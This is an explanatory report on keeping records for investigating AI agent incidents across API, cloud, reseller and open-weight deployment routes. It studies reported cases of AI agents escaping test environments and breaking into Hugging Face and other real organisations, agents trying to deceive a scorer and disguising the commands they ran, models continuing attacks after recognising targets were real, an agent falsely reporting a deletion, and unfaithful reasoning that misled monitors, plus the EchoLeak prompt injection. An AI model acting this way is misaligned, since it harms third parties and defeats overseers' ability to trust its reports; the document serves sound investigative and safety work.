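# Keeping records of AI use after developers lose contact with users

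## How developers lose contact with the people who use their models

The organisation that trains an AI model, its developer, often knows little about how the model is used afterwards. Other companies build it into their own software, and cloud platforms rent it out. Business customers buy access on terms that forbid the developer to keep what they send, and some developers publish the model for anyone to download. If the model then causes harm, through misuse or unintended behaviour, an investigator will want records of what happened, and the developer may not have any.

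### Models, agents and logs

Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe weights as the parameters that fix a model's behaviour by setting how much each aspect of the input counts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so many developers guard them closely. Others release them, which makes the model open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model in its glossary as one that anyone on the internet can download and then use or modify without restriction. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan and colleagues avoid the term because most of these releases leave out the training data or the full code.

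A prompt is what a person or program sends to a model, and the output is what the model returns. People type prompts into an app, and software sends them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. A company that wants to use a model in its own website will usually do so through an API, and the model's weights stay on someone else's machines.

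Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, define an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. It uses tools such as a web browser, works in a loop, and determines for itself how to complete the task. A chatbot holds a conversation and uses tools mainly to meet a specific request. There is no sharp line between the two, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree.

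An online shop might want a customer-service agent that reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the courier's tracking system and, if the parcel is lost, issues a refund. If it couldn't issue refunds, it would be closer to a chatbot with a search function. The order database, the tracking system and the refund system are the agent's tools. Ordinary code, called scaffolding, assembles each prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results to the model. The prompt also includes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which might set a refund limit.

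While the agent works, the software around it can write an activity log, which is a time-ordered record of what went into and came out of a model or agent. For one complaint, the log might hold the customer's message, the standing instructions, the model's reasoning trace (the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts), the call to the order database, the database's reply, the refund and the closing message, each with a timestamp. The log includes both content, meaning the text, images or code in the prompts and outputs, and metadata, meaning other facts about a request, such as the time, account, model version and length. Companies often agree to delete the content but continue to keep the metadata.

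The shop is the operator, since it runs the agent for its own purposes, and its customers are the users. An intermediary is any party between developer and operator, such as a cloud platform or a software vendor. Chan and colleagues divide the roles differently. They count the people who write the scaffolding as developers, and use "deployer" for whoever runs the system and serves it to users, which could be the developer, an intermediary or the shop. Limiting "developer" to the organisation that trained the model is more useful for thinking about lost contact, because that organisation is the one that sees less of how the model is used.

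### What contact consists of

A developer has contact with an operator to the extent that it can observe the use, identify the operator, send notices, change or withdraw access, and obtain evidence later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an arrangement in which contact is nearly complete. The developer serves the model through its own API, so it can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules, and patch or withdraw the model if it proves hazardous.

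The five abilities come together in that arrangement, but each depends on something different. To observe use, a developer needs requests to pass through machines or filters it controls. To identify the operator, it needs an account with a reliable name attached, which can exist even if nobody reads what passes through it. To send notices, it needs only a working address. Control over access depends on who runs the weights. Producing evidence later depends on storage, since a developer could screen every request as it arrives and be unable to produce any of them an hour later.

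Even when a developer has contact with its users, people outside the company don't necessarily learn much about how its models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on their disclosures, and the use of models after release was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

### One agent by six routes

Suppose the developer sells access to its model in every available way and also publishes the weights, so the shop can build the same agent by any of these routes.

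In the simplest arrangement, a shop's staff set up the agent in the developer's own app and give it complaints to handle there. Every prompt, output and tool call passes through the developer's servers, and the shop has a named account. The developer can show a notice on the screen and replace the model overnight. Even so, less evidence may remain later. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, qualifying organisations can configure how long OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps their data.

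With direct API access, the shop writes its own scaffolding. The developer still receives every prompt, but each prompt contains only what the scaffolding puts into it. The developer can see the model's refund request and the confirmation that the shop's code returns, but not whether the money moved. It knows the shop as the account holder and may know nothing about the shop's customers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) grant that even API providers have a narrow view of what their models are used for downstream, though their main concern is how much less developers can see of open-weight models. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it.

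The shop might instead buy the same API under zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. The agent behaves much as before. Under this term, OpenAI leaves the content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and makes the customer responsible for its own users' conduct, but it still has account data and metadata and can still write to the customer. *Covered Models* describes a zero-retention option that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers to some customers of its most capable systems. The option affects only the storage and review of data. Automated classifiers still screen all traffic in transit, labeling requests as harmful or harmless, and Anthropic still enforces its rules. A developer in this position could block the shop's agent and have no stored text to show why.

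On a cloud platform, the shop's account is with the cloud company, which runs the model on its own infrastructure. AWS's *Data retention* gives the terms for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business offers other companies' models. AWS does not currently share customers' prompts and outputs with the developer. Some developers allow access to a particular model only if this content is available for human review, in which case AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and does any reviewing itself. If the shop has set its account to zero retention and calls such a model, the request fails.

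Cloud providers and developers similarly split knowledge of who the customers are and the job of notifying them. AWS considers exemptions from retention account by account, in coordination with the developer, so the developer presumably learns some operators' names, but the procedure wouldn't give it all of them. Anthropic tells customers that they may hear from either Anthropic or their cloud provider that they are eligible for zero retention.

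Many shops would never deal with a model company or a cloud platform, because they would buy help-desk software from a vendor that has built the agent into its product. The developer's customer is then the vendor. If the vendor uses the ordinary API, the developer sees the traffic, but one shop's complaints arrive mixed with those of the vendor's other clients, perhaps with no way to tell them apart. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes an earlier finding that developers do not know how others are using their model unless a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from its own customer, and passes the information back. Any notice the developer sends goes to the vendor, which may not forward it. If the developer withdraws access by closing the vendor's account,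 it stops the agents of all the vendor's clients at once. Limits on records can also apply to a vendor's clients. Anthropic, for example, lets certain products built on Claude extend zero retention to their own business customers. A developer is in much the same position when a reseller sells bare access, with no product around it.

Finally, the shop can download the weights and run the agent on its own server. Tse and colleagues write that after an open release, developers can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, and that an improved version helps only the operators who choose to install it. Nobody can recall the copies, and although a licence may forbid certain uses, Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce. The developer can publish a warning to notify the shop, but the shop may not read it.

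The table shows what the developer can do on each route. Contracts differ, so the entries describe what usually applies under terms like those above. The last column lists parties that could hold an activity log, whether or not they do.

| Route | Observe use | Identify the operator | Send notices | Change or withdraw access | Obtain evidence later | Who could hold an activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
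| Developer's own app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until deletion | Developer |
| Direct API | Yes, for what reaches the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for about 30 days | Developer, shop |
| API under zero data retention | Only by automated checks in transit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Metadata; content only under exceptions | Shop |
| Cloud platform | Little; the platform handles the content | Sometimes, through the platform | Directly or through the platform | Through the platform | Only from the platform or the shop | Cloud platform, shop |
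| Reseller or embedded product | Mixed traffic from many clients, at best | Only with the vendor's help | Through the vendor | Only for the vendor as a whole, in most cases | Mixed traffic while it lasts; otherwise from the vendor | Vendor, shop, sometimes developer or cloud platform |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | Public warnings only | No | Only from the shop or its suppliers | Shop, or a company that hosts the model for it |

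Zero data retention and downloaded weights both leave the developer without a transcript. Under zero data retention, the developer can still identify whom to contact and can shut the agent off, but it can do neither with downloaded weights.

The shop appears in nearly every row of the last column, which is a problem if its own conduct is in question. Other firms may hold partial records. Chan and colleagues point out that tool providers can keep their own logs, so the courier could have a record of the agent's tracking requests whichever route the shop had chosen, but it would have no record of the complaint or the refund.

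### Three purposes of records

People who ask for "monitoring" or "logging" of AI may want to detect harm as it happens, investigate it afterwards, or hold someone responsible for it. Each requires different information, and a company can do one well and the others not at all.

Misuse can be detected without keeping a record. Chan and colleagues compare detection to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping a history of the chat. Because the filter has to act immediately, it works best for breaches of clear rules. Anthropic says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, and gives this as its reason for keeping at least 30 days of data by default on its most capable models. Detection can therefore require keeping records for a short time, though for a different reason than an inquiry does.

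An investigation starts from a harm that has already occurred and works back to its causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an example almost identical to the shop's case. A customer-support agent gives good personalized advice by looking up each customer's order history, but the order system limits how many requests it accepts. When the agent reaches the limit, it falls back on generic advice. No single reply would trigger a filter, and someone who had only the replies would see an agent of uneven quality and might well blame the model. The cause is the failed lookups, and to find it an investigator needs a log that includes what the tools returned.

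Responsibility depends on who was involved. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that link an action to a particular agent, and through it to the user, developer and deployer. A verified account name may be enough to establish who ran an agent, even after all records of its activity are gone. If the agent ran on an anonymous server, investigators could have a full transcript and learn in detail how a failure happened, but still be unable to identify anyone responsible.

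Losing contact with users hampers investigation most, because investigators need detailed information some time after the event. A filter that ran at the time doesn't help them if it left no record, and a name does little to explain why an agent acted as it did. But detailed records can also expose users. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people now do for themselves, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The question is therefore which records would still let someone work out what happened after the developer has lost contact, how much keeping them would cost, and how far it would compromise privacy and security.

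## What an investigation has to establish

Someone investigating a harm caused by an AI agent has to establish what happened, which model and version did it, who was operating it, why it acted that way, and whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

Different parties tend to hold the answers. Suppose the online shop's agent sends out four hundred refunds in one night. The shop's payment records will show what happened, down to the minute, but not whether a customer tricked the agent, the shop's staff had removed the refund limit that afternoon, or the developer had just replaced the model. The version matters because developers change their models often, and one model can behave quite differently under another system prompt or with its safeguards switched off. Anyone who wants to stop the agent or claim the money back needs the operator's name. If the fault is in the model, other shops'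 agents presumably have it too, so repairing one agent achieves very little.

### Finding the cause

Ezell and colleagues built their framework to explain why an agent acted as it did. They took the idea from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through flight conditions and crew supervision to the airline's practices. Their version sorts the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

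System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data, the human feedback on its answers, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. A fault in any of these can cause a class of incidents. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even OpenAI could only hypothesize that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial.

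Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent had. A tool may have been out of service or had more privileges than the task needed. Someone may have planted text in a web page or an email to hijack the agent, a technique known as prompt injection.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled what it had, whether in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website would make an error of observation if it overlooked existing code and wrote a duplicate. Building its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one was available would be an error of decision. Ezell and colleagues define these errors by what an observer can find in the agent's outputs and behaviour, and don't assume that agents think as people do.

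In this scheme, the cognitive error comes directly before the harm, and the other factors contribute to that error. Each factor may need a different fix. After a prompt injection, for example, the developer might improve input filtering, and the operator might keep the agent away from websites known to contain hostile text.

The paper then matches eighteen kinds of information to the causes they can help identify. Grouped, they look like this:

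| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, system artifacts such as code | Yes | No | No |
| User prompts, outside information given to the model, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact settings and version, access to the model itself (mainly for rerunning the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

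A company that keeps users' prompts and tools' replies but discards the model's reasoning and actions can study the circumstances of a failure, but it may not be able to tell whether the model misunderstood something or made a bad decision. Metadata presumably has three entries because it ties the other records to a time, a session and a model, since a list of timestamps would explain little by itself.

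A reasoning trace may contain a false assumption or a plainly stated plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. They also cite research by OpenAI staff in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide it. An investigator would therefore want to compare the trace with what the agent did.

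They advise developers and deployers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component for an initial period, and to extend it if someone needs to investigate. They recommend a longer initial period where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, as with agents that help people make financial decisions or can spend from their accounts. Companies would also keep a change log for each model version. An incident report would contain only redacted extracts, and investigators could ask for the rest.

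Ezell and colleagues accept that zero data retention may make a fuller investigation impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse by the customers who get it. Those rules only help with malicious customers, though. A reputable company's agent can still malfunction, and having screened the company won't help investigators find the cause.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Public accounts were enough to identify a factor of each kind. Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the hostile input or catch the harmful output, and an attacker could place text in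 an inbox that Copilot could read. But Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's wishes, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

Those two failures would probably need different repairs. To tell them apart and judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, investigators would need the activity log, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defences, none of which were public.

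EchoLeak was still an easy case in one respect, because everyone knew which product had failed and which company to ask. The framework largely assumes that knowledge. It says every incident report should include the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can group incidents with the same source, but a victim who doesn't know whose agent did the damage can't supply those details.

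### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend, intruders reached part of its production systems and took credentials and some internal data. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the whole operation to an autonomous system of AI agents.

By then its staff had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. They could reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They used AI to read the log in hours instead of the usual days. They ran an open-weight model on their own machines because commercial providers' safeguards blocked requests full of real attack commands.

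From all this, Hugging Face knew what had happened, but not which model had powered the agents. It couldn't tell whether the intruder had bypassed the safeguards on a hosted model or used an open-weight model without any. The software around the model looked like a tool for security research, but that revealed little about the model itself. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face had also been fortunate in its evidence. Its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27, and Schneier (2026) quotes the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company had recovered about 17,600 actions, taken between July 9 and July 13, from the agents' own logs and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had taken over a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) belonging to a customer of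 another infrastructure company, and had used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs there while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them against its own platform's logs. Without the agents' logs, it would have seen only the activity that reached its own machines.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but agents found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might host material relevant to the test, and tried to get it.

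OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Another alert on July 5 led responders to a serious compromise of an internal software service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant. OpenAI had ample records of its agents' behaviour by then but was slow to see their significance.

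The dates below come from Hugging Face's disclosure, its later technical account and OpenAI's statements and report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Record involved | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment and, from July 11, break into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI's transcripts, Hugging Face's platform logs | Nothing until someone read them |
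| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Log of more than 17,000 events | What happened, but not the model or operator |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data | None | Nothing |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | OpenAI's security monitoring | That OpenAI's agents had misbehaved inside OpenAI |
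| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asks Hugging Face to replace them | Those files, compared with Hugging Face's findings | Who the operator was |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI's evaluation records | Which models were involved |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical account | Agents' logs matched to platform logs | The detailed sequence, and a first view of the motive |
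| July 28 | OpenAI reports that agents had also used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI's wider review | Part of what had happened elsewhere |

Neither company alone could have made the comparison that linked the attack to OpenAI on July 20. When OpenAI asked for help revoking credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation had found they were stolen. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as the best detail of the story: OpenAI learned from the reply to its own request that it was behind the attack. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name.

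Chance also played a part in OpenAI's discovery of its own role. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert on July 19, almost a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. According to OpenAI, this activity played no part in the earlier attack. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as just a customer of Hugging Face.

A server name can lead to an organisation, but it doesn't identify the model, since a company like OpenAI runs many. Identifying the model took OpenAI's own records. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model had been unknown until the company's statement. The statement (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, which OpenAI described a week later as an internal research prototype never intended for release. The technical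 report attributes most of the intrusion to the prototype and lists what individual GPT-5.6 agents did.

An investigator who knew only the model's name could have been misled, because they would not know whether the commercial version or the test version had done the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but in these tests it ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that screen customers' requests. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

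Once people knew who the operator was, they could argue about responsibility. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

### What the agents' reasoning added

Actions alone can give some evidence of motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. Carreira concluded that they were mapping what they could do and weren't trying to break things. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark. From this, and with OpenAI's role by then public, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI's July statement gave much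 the same explanation.

Outside investigators who could read the agents' reasoning came to a somewhat different view. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to their message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

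According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had little need to steal answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the expected ones. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never added such a check.

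Ezell and colleagues would call this an error of understanding, and nobody could have found it in a list of commands. OpenAI's records also show the other two kinds of factor. The context included tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. For system factors, OpenAI reviewed reasoning traces from the models' training and found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had become more common as training went on, sometimes because they had earned a reward. So part of the explanation was in records made before the evaluation began, which only the developer had.

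Even this evidence left out a small fraction of the relevant activity, METR reports, and the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had made it look in places as if they had run one command when they had run another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI, however, writes that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Regardless of how the two accounts fit together, investigators can trust a transcript more if they can check it against a record that the agent could not change.

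### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23, two days after the announcement. Staff examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. By July 24 they had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

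The earliest incident dated from April. The discovery delay, the time between a harmful event and when someone starts to look into it, was therefore at least twelve weeks, longer than the 30 days for which developers often keep customers' data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had known that it had a problem, but these incidents were discovered only through the developer's transcripts.

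All three began the same way. Anthropic gave the model an exercise in breaking into a fictional target and told it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the internet access was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment. The models ended up on real systems and attacked them as part of the exercise.

A log of actions would have shown three models breaking into real companies. The reasoning traces showed that they had treated the evidence in front of them quite differently:

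- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organisation in four runs. In each it came to recognise that the target was real, and in each it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.
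- An internal research model treated its targets as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that one was real and stopped of its own accord.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were following instructions and were mostly mistaken about where they were. The traces support this view for much of what happened, but less well for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that models which recognised a real system and kept going did so because they thought it was part of the challenge, but it reports this reasoning in only two of the four individual runs. Anthropic also says the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

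OpenAI and Anthropic were both unusually well placed to investigate. Each was running its own model, so it had no customer to identify, no contract that forbade it to keep the data and no intermediary to ask. It knew which model and settings it had used in each run, and had kept transcripts that included the model's reasoning. OpenAI could look back into the training to find out how its model had come to behave this way, and Anthropic could search every relevant run in a day or so. Hardly any of this would have been available if the agents had been working for someone else.

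### The same intrusion with an unknown operator

Suppose the intrusion at Hugging Face had gone the same way, except that the agents used downloaded weights and ran on a server rented by someone unknown to both Hugging Face and the model's developer.

Hugging Face could still have worked out most of what happened on its own systems. It would still have needed some luck to recover the agents' logs from the outside sandbox, and it would have learned little about what the agents did before they got there.

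An operator with something to hide would probably have stayed unknown, because the link on July 20 came about only when OpenAI contacted its own victim. The infrastructure could easily have led investigators to the wrong people, since the sandbox belonged to another company's customer and the agents had got into the storage account with a stranger's leaked credentials. The server name might have helped if it pointed to a hosting company that knew who its customer was, and if the police could get the customer's name in time.

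No one could have said with confidence which model it was, either. The developer would have had no run records to search. If a model's weights are open, investigators can obtain it and try to reproduce its behaviour, which is more access than most companies give outsiders. But they would first have to know which model to download, and the operator might have modified it.

Without OpenAI's records, investigators would have had to guess the reason for the attack. They could have noticed the simulated commands and the interest in benchmark data, but not the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, which was recorded only in the agents' reasoning. They also couldn't have told whether a person had ordered the break-in or the agents had decided on it themselves. Hugging Face was in almost exactly this position on July 16, when it wrote that the attacker might have used a model with its safeguards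 bypassed. Investigators would very likely have recorded a case of agents exceeding their instructions as an ordinary crime committed with AI.

To help find other victims, Hugging Face could have published the traces the intruder left, so that other companies could search their own systems for them. That works only if those companies look, and the two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed they had been attacked. Anthropic began its review because a named developer had described what its own models did during an evaluation. An anonymous break-in would have given Anthropic much less reason to check its own evaluations.

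## Activity logs and the records needed to rerun a model

OpenAI and Anthropic could explain what their agents had done because they had kept complete transcripts. Other companies may keep much less, and an investigator can use only the records that survive.

### What each layer of a log adds

In an invented case, the online shop has a second agent that looks after its computer systems. One night an employee asks it to free up disk space, and by morning the database of customers and their orders is gone.

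Suppose only the metadata survives. The investigator can see that the agent worked from 2:04 to 2:31 a.m. under that employee's account, called a particular version of the model 38 times, and connected to the database server. But the investigator can't tell from the metadata what the employee asked for, or even whether the agent deleted the database. Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Azure AI services relies on records like these. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which services were involved. They then look at what data the system accessed, and use this context to assess alerts such as a suspected prompt injection.

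The employee had written, "Please clear out old test data, we're short of space." The system prompt forbade deleting live customer data, and the agent reported in its closing message that it had removed an unused test database. So nobody had ordered the deletion, and the agent's report was false. But the investigator still can't tell from the prompts and outputs whether the agent mistook one database for another or knew what it was deleting.

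The reasoning trace suggests that the model made a mistake. Before the deletion, the model wrote that a database called "customers_old" looked like an outdated copy and that nothing seemed to be using it. From the trace alone, though, the investigator can't tell whether the model had checked either point or assumed both.

The tool calls and their results show that the agent had checked the database before deleting it. The agent had searched the shop's internal wiki and found a page listing "customers_old" as retired. It had also queried the server and found that no programs were connected to that database. It then sent the deletion command, which the server confirmed. Ezell and colleagues also advise developers to record how an agent gained access to each tool. Here, that record would show that the agent had used an administrator's password, which someone had left in a configuration file.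 If the shop's software included a filter to block dangerous commands, the filter's log might show why it did not block this one.

The investigator still doesn't know why a "retired" database contained live data. A month earlier, the shop had moved its customers to a new database, found a fault and gone back to the old one, but nobody had corrected the wiki. The server had reported no connections because the website was down for nightly maintenance. An activity log can't capture these facts about outside systems because it covers only what passed through the agent. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, from before, during and after the agent's use of it. The shop would need the server's logs and a copy of its settings from that night. Without them, it might replace the model but leave the wiki page and the password in place.

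The developer could keep everything up to the tool results, if its contract allowed it. Only the shop and its suppliers could record the state of the server.

### How far to trust the reasoning

The view that the deletion was an honest mistake is based partly on the model's reasoning trace. Researchers have good evidence that many traces are not faithful, meaning that they don't reflect what led the model to its answer.

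In one common test, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt, pick out the cases in which the model relied on it, and check whether the trace mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that relied on hints acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. So if someone had planted an instruction in the shop's wiki, the agent might have followed it without the trace mentioning it.

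Another test removes steps from the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to sixteen leading models. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps changed the answer when removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on school mathematics problems, but a reasoning mode of Grok-4 scored only 1.4% when classifying the sentiment of a text. Low scores don't always mean that a trace is misleading. Classifying sentiment takes little reasoning, and if a model makes the same point twice, removing one of the two steps may not change its answer.

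How faithful a model's written reasoning is seems to depend a good deal on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to reason to do the task well. It also cites more recent work in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Finding the right database on an unfamiliar server probably does require reasoning, so the shop's trace should be better evidence than the trace from a quiz question. It could still leave out the decisive factor. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research showing that models can appear faithful and yet be hard to monitor because of such omissions.

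In July 2026, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real companies largely to the models' mistaken belief that they were in a simulation. It based this explanation on the models' reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation in a longer assessment and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

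Most of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published a malicious software package. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, out of context, to separate instances of the same model, which classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence but had interpreted it differently while pursuing the task.

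Anthropic also replayed the transcript from a point just before the model committed to its plan, and changed the evidence the model saw. When the evidence looked more real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside its test environment stayed at about 45%, which suggests that belief in a simulation was not driving the attack. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

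Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and does not conclude that it was lying. It regards its readings of the model's internal activity as only weak support for a gap between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. It still trusts reasoning traces and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But a biased trace can mislead readers. Anthropic found that some new monitors it tested, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the claim that the environment was simulated as true.

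An investigator with only the log would probably have accepted the claim too. Anthropic could test the claim because it still had the model and could rerun it.

### What a rerun needs

A rerun gives the model the same input again, either from the start or from a chosen point in the transcript. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, list what determines the output of a language model on a server:

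*y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)*

Here *y* is the output and *x* is the prompt. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. The seed, *s*, is the number that starts the random number generator. *M* is the model's code and weights, and *D* is the deployment, meaning the serving software, the type of chip and how the work is divided among chips. *T* is a set of fixed choices about how the chips do their arithmetic. *B* is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests the server was processing at the same moment.

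The investigator would also need the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the temperature, the seed and the model version. For severe cases, they suggest that developers let investigators work with the model on site or through a special interface, in the software environment used during the incident.

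For an agent, each prompt *x* includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, the documents that the agent retrieved and the results of its earlier tool calls, as well as the user's request. The investigator needs the text exactly as the agent received it. If someone at the shop corrected the wiki the next morning, a rerun that fetched the page again would give the agent different information and might not end in a deletion.

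Tools also make a run hard to repeat, since nobody would rerun a deletion on a live database. The investigator can give the model the recorded tool results as long as it repeats the same commands, but there is no recorded result for a new command. In its longer replays, Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the tools' replies, which Anthropic acknowledges could not perfectly reproduce the original environment.

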